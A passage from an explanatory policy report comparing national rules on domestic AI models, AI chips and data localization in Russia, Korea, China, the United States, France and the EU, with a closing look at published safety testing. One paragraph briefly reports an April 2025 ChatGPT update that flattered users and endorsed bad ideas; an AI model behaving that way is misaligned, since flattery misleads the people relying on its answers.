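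Restrictions on Chinese models are firmer. In early 2025 the Navy, NASA and several states, including Texas and New York, barred the DeepSeek app from official devices or networks. Congress went further in the defence policy act signed in December 2025, ordering the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, from its systems. A bill introduced in June 2025 proposed excluding Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean AI from the whole federal government.

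These rules work well against apps but poorly against model weights. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to remove Chinese political censorship. An agency using it would have an American supplier and could run it in an American data centre, but a Chinese company did nearly all of the training. The April instruction does not settle whether such a model counts as American AI. A ban on DeepSeek's products may cover it, depending on how the buyer interprets "made by".

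An executive order of July 2025 also requires the language models that US agencies buy, including American ones, to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Russia, China and the United States thus all apply some test of viewpoint to state-approved AI. The consequences of failing it are much harsher in China, where an unregistered service cannot lawfully be offered to the public.

### France's purchases from Mistral

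France does not require public bodies to use French models, but its government favors the obvious domestic supplier, Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement giving the military and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models, which would run on French infrastructure. The state employment agency, France Travail, also works with the company. In November 2025 France and Germany announced plans with Mistral and the German software company SAP to develop AI for both countries' administrations.

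France buys French AI through individual contracts rather than mandating its use, partly because of procurement law. EU rules forbid a French ministry to prefer a French company over one from another member state, and international commitments open many larger contracts to American bidders. Member states may depart from the ordinary rules for defence purchases to protect essential security interests. A general order to use French AI would therefore invite a legal challenge, while a military contract with Mistral is unlikely to face one.

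Whether Mistral counts as French also depends on the test. It would probably pass Korea's, because it trains its own models. Russia's requirement that citizens without a second nationality control more than half the votes would be much harder to meet. Mistral's largest shareholder since September 2025 is the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, with about 11%, and its investors include American venture funds and Nvidia. Mistral also trains its models on Nvidia's processors, and French purchases from the company don't change that.

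A French ministry can still choose an American or Chinese model unless another rule, such as one on sensitive data, prevents it. The preference therefore shifts public users towards Mistral without removing any model from the wider market.

### One model under five sets of rules

If a local company retrained Qwen and offered the result to a government office, its treatment would depend on the country. In Russia, the model could qualify as national under the November draft, but never as sovereign. Korea would disqualify it from the contest, though the company could still sell it. In China, registration would be fairly easy because Qwen is already registered. An American agency would have to decide for itself whether the product was American, and a French agency could buy it if the company won the tender.

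These tests of origin don't measure whether the extra training damaged the safeguards Alibaba built in. Korea's rule at least makes the developer responsible for the whole model, because the developer can't blame a foreign base model for a fault. In Russia, a model can qualify as national even if the company fully in charge of it has never seen its original training data.

| Rule | Who must obey | Test of "local" | Models shut out | Models let in |
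|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: Law 243-FZ, statuses from March 2027 | Users in sectors the government names, such as state information systems | Russian control and data centres; sovereign models also need fully Russian, reproducible development | ChatGPT; foreign models not in use there by March 2027 | GigaChat, probably Yandex's new base model; perhaps Qwen derivatives as "national" |
| Korea: national model contest, two finalists due February 2027 | Teams seeking state support | Team resets the weights and trains them itself | None from the market; Naver's lost support over the Qwen encoder | LG, SK Telecom and Upstage models still competing |
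| China: registration, in force since August 2023 | Providers of public AI services | No formal origin test; security assessment, licences and official discretion | Major Western models, in practice | Registered Chinese models, including inside foreign devices |
| United States: purchasing preference since October 2025, plus bans on DeepSeek | Federal agencies; some states for DeepSeek | Developed and produced in the United States, with no set share | DeepSeek at the Pentagon and on many official devices | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models; derivatives of Chinese models unclear |
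| France: contracts with Mistral, military agreement since January 2026 | Nobody; individual public buyers choose | None in law; French company and hosting in practice | None by this preference alone | Mistral's models first, others through ordinary tenders |

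## How do rules favouring domestic chips affect which models can be run?

A government can narrow the choice of models without mentioning models, by deciding which chips a data centre may use. Developers write and tune a model for particular chips. Adapting it to run on others can take months, make it slower, or cost more than it is worth. China has gone furthest with rules of this kind.

### How chips limit the choice of model

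Running a model mostly means multiplying very large tables of numbers. Small programs called kernels tell a chip how to do this quickly, and a kernel written for one maker's chips usually doesn't run on another's. Most developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own processors. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, has different software for its Ascend chips.

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of six of its software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, including kernels for multiplying matrices and a library that passes data between chips (Shan and Patel, 2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*). Adapting a model to a new chip costs about the same however much people use the model. A $1 million adaptation adds 10 cents per chip-hour to a model that will run for 10 million chip-hours, and $10 per chip-hour to one that will run for 100,000. Engineers therefore adapt popular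 models first, and may never adapt a specialised one, such as a small model that screens a chatbot's answers for medical errors.

Developers who already design for the permitted chips have an advantage. DeepSeek designed its V4 model partly to run on Ascend chips (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), but a Chinese factory that wants to run Meta's Llama on them needs a version adapted for them.

The memory on a server's chips limits the size of the model it can run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes each, hold 1,128 gigabytes, so the model just fits in one server. Eight of Huawei's older Ascend 910B chips, with 64 gigabytes each, hold 512 gigabytes, so the operator would have to link several servers, compress the model to less than half its size or choose a smaller one.

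A model can also run on a chip but be too slow or scarce to be of much use. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said its capacity to serve users would be limited until Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips arrived in the second half of the year, the South China Morning Post reported. DeepSeek also expected those chips to let it cut the price of V4-Pro, the larger version, according to Fortune (2026). V4-Pro already cost only $3.48 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output, compared with $25 to $30 for the leading American models.

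### What China requires

The strictest known Chinese instruction on AI chips is unpublished. In November 2025 two people told Reuters that new data centres with any state funding had to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), which carried the Reuters story, adds that most Chinese data centres have received some state money, so the guidance could apply widely. The sources did not know whether it applied nationwide.

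By June 2026, Chinese officials were drafting a plan for a national network of data centres that would reserve at least 80% of the core technology for local suppliers. The network would cost about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years, Constantin (2026) reports in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, citing Bloomberg. The effect of the 80% requirement depends on what officials count. A site with 80 domestic chips and 20 foreign chips that are each four times as powerful would be 80% domestic by number of chips but 50% domestic by computing power.

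Published documents are milder. In September 2026 the industry ministry's five-year plan called for more work to adapt computing facilities to domestic chips, 凤凰网 reported. Guangdong province's plan of 26 November "encourages" computing centres to use domestic chips first, according to a separate 凤凰网 report.

Private companies need permission to import Nvidia's better chips. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could apply to buy limited numbers of H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Officials also wanted companies to prioritise Chinese chips for inference, meaning running a finished model, and to keep the H200s for training. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of each company's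 allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in November that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Each H200 can do roughly 0.99 quadrillion operations a second at the standard 16-bit precision, so together they could provide about 590 exaflops (billion billion operations a second). Guangdong, one of China's richest provinces, aims to have 1,000 exaflops by 2028.

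The Chinese rules are not a complete ban. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card that US rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

### American export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It barred the H200 until President Trump agreed to allow sales to approved customers. Since January 2026 it has reviewed applications one by one, and it has approved ten Chinese companies. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

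Washington then restricted Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips in overseas data centres (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that the rule took effect on 19 November. Beijing had been pushing Chinese companies to keep their H200s abroad, so the American rule narrows one way around the Chinese rule.

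Because the US and Chinese governments restrict the same chips, it is hard to tell how much of China's shortage each has caused. Nvidia says its share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from 95% in 2022 to zero by late 2025, and both governments contributed. The chips in Hong Kong are better evidence of the effect of Chinese policy alone, since they were waiting for Beijing's approval, not Washington's.

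### DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after its R1 model became famous that January. DeepSeek first tried to train on Ascend, and Huawei sent engineers to help, but it could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend only for inference. The newspaper's anonymous sources said the failure was the main reason DeepSeek missed a planned May launch, though slow data labelling also contributed to the delay.

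Training is harder to move to domestic chips than inference. Thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, constantly exchanging results, and one unreliable connection can stop them all. Each copy of a finished model runs on far fewer chips, and a fault affects only the people using that copy.

DeepSeek has since made progress on both. In April 2026 Huawei said its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Huawei did not say how large a part. At the time, the most advanced Chinese models still relied on American chips for training.

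On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run the newer V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950 chips, and said the system already handles large-scale traffic from real users (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). By the company's measurements, half of requests got their first word within 277 milliseconds, and each user's answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads (凤凰网, *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码*, 2026).

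Each Ascend chip took in 929,600 tokens of input a second, but 97.2% of that input repeated text that the system had already processed and stored. Only about 26,000 tokens a second needed fresh computation. A service whose users ask unrelated questions would get much lower throughput from the same chip. 凤凰网's report includes no matching test on Nvidia chips, so the figures show that Ascend can serve this model well but not how it compares with Nvidia.

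A domestic-chip rule no longer excludes a capable model like V4.1 Flash, as it might have in 2025. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. They argue that DeepSeek cannot buy enough computing power elsewhere, and that Huawei needs a leading developer to prove that its chips work. A smaller developer has less to offer Huawei and may not get the same help.

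### How far behind China's computing power is

Even if every model ran well on Huawei's Ascend chips, China would have too few chips to run them as widely as American companies do. Somala and Bye of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (September 2026) that Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are weaker and it makes fewer of them. They consider Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030.

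In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. The site can supply up to 286 megawatts to its AI computers.

This estimate does not describe China as a whole. In July 2026 Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, reportedly completed a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only domestic chips (Hsiao, 2026, *China's Z.ai reportedly powers up 1GW data center*). That would be more than three times Horinger's power, although builders often quote the power a site will draw at full capacity.

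Market sources told Liu (2026), in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms*, that Chinese AI companies are buying more local chips under direct pressure from Beijing. But SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, cannot easily expand, because American sanctions limit its access to equipment. In Grossman's analysis, when domestic supply cannot easily expand, a content rule mostly raises the price of the domestic input.

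### Brazil and India

Other governments have attached milder conditions to AI hardware. Brazil's Redata scheme, created in September 2025, suspended federal taxes on data-centre equipment. It also suspended import duty, but only for products with no Brazilian equivalent. Since no Brazilian company makes advanced AI processors, an operator could import Nvidia chips duty-free and still have a reason to buy Brazilian cabinets or power equipment. The condition would hardly affect which models the data centre could run. Redata began as a provisional measure, which lapsed in February 2026 when Congress did not convert it into law in time.

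India's procurement preference could have more effect. If AI chips account for 70% of a server's cost, an Indian company that imports the chips and makes everything else at home reaches only 30% local content. Its server is then Class II and ranks behind any Class I rival. In practice the government has not let the preference block its AI programme. Nvidia H100s and H200s made up about 14,000 of the roughly 18,700 processors that suppliers offered in the first round of its subsidised computing scheme in 2025.

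### What this does to safety

Some people worry that scarce computing power leaves less for testing, though nobody appears to have measured this. The shortage probably doesn't affect China's compulsory registration test, which is small. A thousand answers of a thousand tokens each would cost $3.48 at V4-Pro's April price. Testing whether a model can carry out long hacking tasks takes far more computing power. Five hundred tasks, tried 20 times each at a million tokens a try, would cost about $35,000 for the output alone, and a developer short of chips would have to take that capacity from its customers or its next training run. Outside testers could be worse off, since an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by late October, about three times its price a year earlier.

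Some evidence from outside China supports the concern that unfamiliar software poses risks. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. In August 2025 a configuration error on its Google-chip servers caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in some answers to English questions, and a separate fault in the software that prepares programs for those chips could make the model skip its most likely next word. Anthropic said its evaluations had missed the drop in quality that users were reporting.

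Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same model's refusals on Ascend and Nvidia chips, so it is unknown whether moving a model to Ascend weakens its safeguards. Anyone can inspect the code DeepSeek released in December, which helps. But a tester who downloads the weights and runs them on Nvidia chips is not testing the service Chinese users get. American guidance from May 2025 warned that using Ascend chips could breach US export rules, which gives foreign testers a reason to avoid those chips.

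Beijing, by contrast, argues that avoiding foreign chips improves security. In July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors. The regulator has published no evidence, so this benefit is also unproven.

Some researchers count slower progress as a gain because it delays the models that carry the greatest risk of loss of control. The estimate of the computing gap has solid evidence behind it, but the argument that a chip rule makes the world safer by widening the gap is fairly weak for China. Officials there want companies to save Nvidia chips for training and use domestic ones for inference, so the policy is meant to slow the development of new models as little as possible. The policy also does nothing to slow American developers.

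In the longer run, the rule gives Chinese chip makers customers and experience, and could increase the world's total computing power. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued for selling chips to China partly on the grounds that dependence on American hardware served American interests. If Huawei's chips become good enough, Washington will no longer be able to slow Chinese AI by withholding Nvidia's chips, whether for military or safety reasons.

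## How do rules on where data is stored and processed affect which models are offered?

A data localization rule can exclude a model without mentioning models or chips, because whatever a user types into a chatbot is data. When a doctor asks a chatbot to summarise a patient's notes, her computer sends them to the machine that runs the model. If that machine is abroad, the notes leave the country, even if the provider deletes them immediately afterwards. Encrypting them in transit does not change this, because the machine normally has to decrypt them before the model can process them. Using a model that runs only in foreign data centres therefore breaks any rule that requires this data to be processed domestically.

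A rule that covers only storage leaves more room for foreign-hosted models. India's central bank lets companies process payments abroad if they delete the foreign copy and bring the data back within one business day or 24 hours, whichever comes first. A bank could in principle run payment records through a foreign-hosted model on those terms. But more than two-thirds of the measures the OECD counted also bar the data from leaving the country.

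### Three ways to comply

The provider, or a cloud company working with it, can run a copy of the model in a regional data centre. Closed models then remain available, but only those the provider chooses to install there. When Anthropic released two models in May 2025, Amazon offered the smaller, Claude Sonnet 4, from American, European and Asian regions, but the larger, Claude Opus 4, only from the United States. A European hospital that had to keep its data in the EU could not get the stronger model through Amazon. Amazon later added European processing for newer Opus models.

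A model can also reach some regions later than others. In June 2024 Amazon offered Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Virginia on the day of its release, and from Frankfurt and Tokyo about six weeks later. Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the main cloud companies have charged 10% more for Anthropic's new models if the customer wants processing kept in a chosen region. One reason is that regional servers sit idle more often. If a country's users need 100 servers in the afternoon and 10 at night, a local site needs all 100, while a worldwide service can use the idle servers for users elsewhere.

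Sometimes a model is offered but turned off by default. In January 2026 Microsoft turned on Anthropic's models by default in its Office assistant in most countries, but left them off in the EU and Britain because the models weren't covered by its promise to process European customers' data in Europe.

A foreign company can also have a local partner run its software. In France, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud technology. S3NS received the SecNumCloud certificate in December 2025, more than four years after Thales and Google announced the plan. The German software company SAP and OpenAI announced a similar arrangement for Germany's public sector in September 2025. The developer of a closed model has to trust the partner with its weights, and the partner has to install and check each new version. This route is therefore likely to bring fewer models and longer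 delays than a regional data centre.

The buyer can also run an open-weight model on its own machines. Small language models run on ordinary computers and large ones on powerful servers (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Cloud and AI development act*, 2026). Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 over its handling of personal data, which the company stored in China. By then anyone could download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model, so a company in Milan could run it without sending data to China.

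This route involves almost no delay but offers fewer models. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, its first open language models in more than five years. Two days later it released the stronger GPT-5, which customers could use only on servers run by OpenAI or Microsoft. A few closed models are available for private installation. Since August 2025 Google has sold a version of Gemini that runs on hardware in the customer's building with no internet connection, though only large institutions are likely to buy it.

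### What older data rules cost

Nobody appears to have measured how many models data localization keeps off the market, but economists have estimated the economic cost of older data rules. In 2014 the Brussels think tank ECIPE estimated how much data regulation lowers productivity in industries that rely on data, then used a standard model of world trade to calculate the effect on GDP. The estimated loss from enacted or proposed rules was 0.1% of GDP in India, 0.4% in the EU and 1.7% in Vietnam. These figures come from simulations and include the effects of data rules other than localization. In 2015 the security company Leviathan compared prices and found that businesses restricted to domestic servers would pay 30% to 60% more for computing in some countries. Cloud companies have opened many regional data centres since then, so the gap is probably smaller now.

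The best measurements concern the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, which restricts transfers of data abroad but doesn't require local storage. The economists Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used records from a large cloud provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the law took effect in 2018, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing. They estimated that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. Most of the GDPR's requirements don't concern location, so this figure doesn't measure the cost of localization.

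An extra 10% for regional processing is small compared with these estimates, and a hospital may well accept it. The lack of some models may matter more to AI users, but price comparisons leave it out.

### The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU has no general rule that public bodies must keep their data in Europe. On 3 June 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which would lead to one. Three non-EU companies hold more than 70% of the European cloud market, and EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The Commission wants to use public purchasing to reduce dependence on non-EU providers.

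The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria for the four "Union assurance levels" into which the proposed law sorts cloud services. At level 1, a provider must be established in the EU and keep its servers and its customers' data there, unless the public buyer asks otherwise. Support staff may work abroad under safeguards. An American company can qualify through a European subsidiary.

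One condition of Level 1 probably excludes Chinese-owned clouds. The owner's home country must have no law requiring companies to report software flaws to the authorities before the flaws are known to have been exploited. China has had such a law since 2021, with a two-day deadline.

At level 2, the staff and all technical support must also be in the EU, and an outside auditor must check the service. The provider has to list its software components and arrange source-code audits of the foreign ones that affect security. A foreign-owned provider can still qualify, but it must show that its owner cannot read customers' data, interrupt the service or make it enforce foreign sanctions that EU law does not recognise.

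Level 3 requires staff to be EU citizens and bars providers under foreign control. The Commission could make an exception for providers from an "associated" country. Such a country must have adequate data protection, an open cloud market, and no power to make its companies disrupt the service or apply its sanctions abroad. The United States would struggle to meet the last condition, since its sanctions law binds American companies everywhere. Level 4 allows no exceptions, and no foreign company may control the development of the service's software.

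### Who would have to buy what

Within a year of the law's entry into force, each member state would have to identify the public activities that help preserve public order, in fields such as defence, policing, health and energy. It would then assign each activity to level 2, 3 or 4, depending on how sensitive the data is and how much harm foreign access or an interruption could do. The Commission could overrule the choice. Bodies that had to change provider would have at most 12 months to do so. All other public bodies would have to use services recognised at level 1.

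About 70% of public activities would fall under level 1, according to *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026). The Commission expects only 10% of uses to need the levels that exclude foreign-controlled providers, according to the University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026). If the two figures count the same things, the remaining 20% or so would fall under level 2.

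| Level | Who would have to use it | Foreign-owned providers | Likely effect on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public bodies outside public-order work | Allowed, if established in the EU | Closed American models stay available from European data centres |
| 2 | Public-order work assigned to this level | Allowed, if the owner is shut out of data and operations | Mostly the same, with a smaller choice of services |
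| 3 | More sensitive public-order work | Barred, except from associated countries | Closed American models only where a European-controlled cloud runs them; open-weight models |
| 4 | The most critical work, such as defence | Barred | European models; foreign ones doubtful |

Buyers could depart from these rules if no recognised service could do the job, if a similar tender in the past year had drawn no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. The first exception could matter a good deal for AI, because an agency might argue that only one model is good enough for its task and that no recognised cloud offers it. To prevent abuse, the proposal would bar buyers from writing a tender so narrowly that only one product fits.

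Private companies in critical sectors, such as banks and energy suppliers, could voluntarily assess their own needs. The Commission could later make the assessment compulsory for them and specify the measures they must take.

### Does the proposal reach models?

The four levels classify cloud services, and none sets conditions on who trained a model or where. A chatbot that a ministry uses over the internet would probably count as a cloud service, so its provider would need recognition. If a ministry ran Qwen on its own servers, it would not be buying a cloud service, so the levels would not apply.

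The rules are less clear when a European cloud hosts a foreign open-weight model. Level 3 appears to allow this if the host blocks any remote feature that could tamper with the service. At level 4, the answer depends on whether a model's weights count as "software", which EU law defines in terms of computer code. Weights are numbers that code uses. If regulators treated them as software, a European host would have to show that Alibaba or Meta did not control the model's development, which would be hard if the host had only downloaded the model.

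Auditors would ask for documents describing each AI model and its training sources to check that customers' data had not been used to train foreign AI. The new proposal would not add any test for wrong or dangerous answers, which fall under the EU's separate AI Act. The levels do not cover hardware either, so a level 4 cloud could run entirely on Nvidia chips.

The rules for comparing bids affect AI systems more directly, because public bodies buying innovative AI systems or cloud services would have to give credit for European technology. The Commission suggests a maximum credit of 15 points out of 120, or 12.5%, and the credit must not decide the contract. This is a lighter preference than China's 20% price discount.

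Recognition could also delay new versions. A national authority would have 60 days to assess an application, and other member states would then have 60 days to object, so approval could take four months after the audit. A recognised provider would have to report changes that might affect its audit. If regulators counted a new model as such a change, each release could lead to another review, though the proposal doesn't require the provider to withhold the model during the review.

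### The dispute over the proposal

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both approve the text under the ordinary legislative procedure, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. In November 2026, members of Parliament were calling for more European control over essential technologies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). By early December, Parliament's two lead negotiators had drafted amendments, but the full assembly had not settled its position. Cattan's *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'* (2026) reports that their draft would tighten the audits, extend stricter duties to private companies and make public bodies justify choosing closed software. The draft would also replace an instruction to spread AI on an "AI first"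 principle with one to adopt it where it is demonstrably suitable and secure. The Council was working on its own amendments.

CCIA, a technology trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, calls the proposal discriminatory. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), it objects that the rules exclude trusted providers because of where they are headquartered. It predicts 27 different national versions of the rules and says no major technology-producing country, the EU included, could meet the conditions for associated status. It wants technical security tests instead of rules about origin.

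CCIA is right that buyers can't judge how well a cloud resists hackers by who owns it, but technical tests don't show whether a foreign court can order the provider to hand over data. Customers can protect stored files by keeping the encryption keys themselves. This protection is weaker for AI because a model generally has to process a prompt in plain text to answer it.

Other critics find the proposal too weak. Irion argues that level 2 leaves room for "sovereign cloud" products from the big American companies, and that the Commission could later add an associated country under political pressure. She also fears that the levels will act as a ceiling, so that a public body in the 70% could not insist on more than level 1. The University of Amsterdam researchers, including Irion, say the law could even stop public bodies from deliberately choosing a European alternative. The wording is ambiguous.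 The European Commission describes level 1 as a minimum, and a level 3 service also meets the level 1 criteria, so a public body could presumably buy a level 3 service, though it is less certain that it could demand one in a tender.

CCIA says that no international provider could satisfy the framework, but the Amsterdam researchers say that American companies may meet many of the requirements at levels 1 and 2. The criteria support the researchers on those two levels and CCIA on levels 3 and 4. By the Commission's estimate, the proposal would therefore close about a tenth of public uses to American-owned clouds.

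Andrii Paziuk makes a different criticism in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Paziuk on Public Authority under the EU Cloud and AI Act* (2026). He argues that the proposal treats a public body mainly as a buyer of certified services, when it must also be able to explain, correct and stop what those services do. A benefits office could buy a level 4 chatbot and still be unable to tell a citizen why they were refused benefits.

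The cost of moving systems is uncertain. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, asked the Commission to include the costs of migrating and adapting systems in its summary of costs and benefits.

### The case for legal control

The strongest reason for these rules is that foreign law can apply to data held by a foreign company. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on data transfers to the United States because American surveillance law did not give Europeans adequate protection. A replacement has been in force since 2023, but the European Commission argues that it doesn't solve the problem of depending on foreign providers.

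Keeping data in Europe does not by itself solve this, because the US CLOUD Act applies to a company wherever its servers are. In June 2025 Microsoft's legal director in France told a Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent, though he said this had never happened. Amazon has reported that it has given the US government no business or government customers' content stored outside the United States since it began publishing the figure in 2020. The legal risk is real, but there is little public evidence that authorities have used this power on such customers.

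A level 1 service from an American company would therefore protect data against careless transfers and access by some foreign staff, but not against an American court order. Level 2 depends on technical barriers that auditors can check. Only levels 3 and 4 would normally rule out a foreign owner.

Storing data locally also makes it easier for the country's own government to obtain. In 2018 Apple moved Chinese users' iCloud accounts to a state-owned company's data centres in Guizhou and began keeping the encryption keys in China. Chinese authorities could then ask for the data under Chinese law, without going through American courts. Whether localization improves privacy depends on which government a person has more reason to fear, and it can reduce privacy for someone in a country without independent courts.

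### How localization affects security

Peter Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo argued in a 2022 paper, *The Effects of Data Localization on Cybersecurity*, that strict localization often weakens the security it is supposed to protect. They reviewed ISO 27002, an international security management standard that then had 14 groups of controls, and concluded that a ban on moving data abroad could prevent a company from fully applying 13 of them. Such a ban would also cut customers off from foreign security services and limit what defenders can tell one another.

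Security teams catch attackers by comparing records from different places. The records might show, for example, that someone used the same internet address to try stolen passwords in São Paulo on Monday and in Delhi on Tuesday. Many laws treat an internet address as personal data. If the Brazilian records cannot leave Brazil, the team in Delhi may not learn that the address is hostile until the attacker has already got in.

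Swire and Kennedy-Mayo analysed legal rules and controls and did not measure break-ins, so they show how localization could harm security, not how often it does. Exempting security records would remove much of the problem. The EU proposal clearly allows such an exemption only at level 1, where technical records of how customers use a service must stay in the EU unless the public buyer explicitly asks otherwise. Sharing those records abroad would therefore depend on the buyer understanding the issue and asking for it. From level 2 upwards, data generated by using the service may not leave the EU in any case.

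AI providers look for misuse in much the same way. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group it linked to the Chinese state using Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. It closed the accounts and warned those affected. If each country's records had to stay in that country, a provider could still spot an abusive account but would find it harder to connect accounts in several countries to one attacker.

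### What a local copy gains and loses

Running an open-weight model on the buyer's own machines gives the strongest protection for data, because the developer never receives the prompts and no foreign court can order it to hand them over. But the developer also can't see misuse. If an employee used a ministry's local model to write malicious software, only the ministry could detect it, and only if it kept logs and reviewed them.

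Localization rules remove less monitoring than it first appears. Amazon says it doesn't pass customers' prompts to the developers of the models it hosts, so part of the monitoring has already moved from the developer to the cloud company. Criminals can also download open-weight models regardless of the rules in their country. The rules mostly remove monitoring of ordinary users in hospitals, banks and offices, where misuse is probably rarer than mistakes.

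Updates matter more for users of locally installed models. In a hypothetical case, a developer finds four serious faults a year and corrects each one in its own service within three days, so its users are exposed for about 12 days a year. A hospital that takes 60 days to test and install each corrected version is exposed for 240 days. Many local operators may never install a new version, since nothing forces them to.

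Staying on an old version sometimes protects users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that caused ChatGPT to flatter people and endorse bad ideas, and began withdrawing it three days later. Users of the hosted service received both the update and its reversal automatically. A hospital running its own copy of a model would get a new version only if it chose to install it, and could test it first.

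Local operators also have to secure their own servers. In September 2025 researchers at the network company Cisco found more than 1,100 servers running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models, exposed on the public internet. About a fifth would answer questions from anyone. Many probably belonged to hobbyists, so the finding can't be used to estimate how many hospitals are exposed, but it shows how easily a private copy can be left open to outsiders.

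The dangerous parts of a provider's control over a model are hard to separate from the safe parts. From level 2 upwards, the EU proposal would require cloud companies to block remote features in foreign software that could disrupt a service, including during updates. This would protect a ministry from a foreign supplier that wanted to switch off or secretly change the ministry's model. Depending on how the host applied the rule, it could also delay a developer that found a dangerous fault and wanted to withdraw the model that day.

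## Are the models that replace the excluded ones less safe?

This depends on which model a rule removes and what people use instead. An American agency that replaces DeepSeek with Claude and a French ministry that picks Mistral over Claude both buy domestic AI, but published tests suggest that Claude resists misuse better than either alternative, so the agency's choice improves safety on this measure and the ministry's reduces it.

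### What developers publish about their tests

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares what nine developers had published by 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each reported on whether their flagship model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, hack into systems or speed up AI research. xAI had reported less. The institute found no such reports for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Z.ai had published a hacking score for GLM-5, but as a measure of ability rather than as part of a risk assessment.

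Outside testing before release follows the same pattern. OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-5.5 to five organisations, including the American and British government institutes. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 to the British one, and Google DeepMind and Meta used private testers. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no such tests, and the institute found no public mention of DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral commissioning any.

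The American record also has gaps. None of the nine companies reported an independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI's outside testers finished only after its staff were already using GPT-5.5 widely, and Google DeepMind has the final say on what its published reports include about outside tests. Companies may also test without publishing. Chinese developers, for example, must pass the registration assessment, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its grades reward companies that publish safety plans.

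A company's home country does not fully predict how much it discloses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure. The six that did not submit their own reports included Anthropic and xAI from the US, Alibaba and DeepSeek from China, and Mistral from France.

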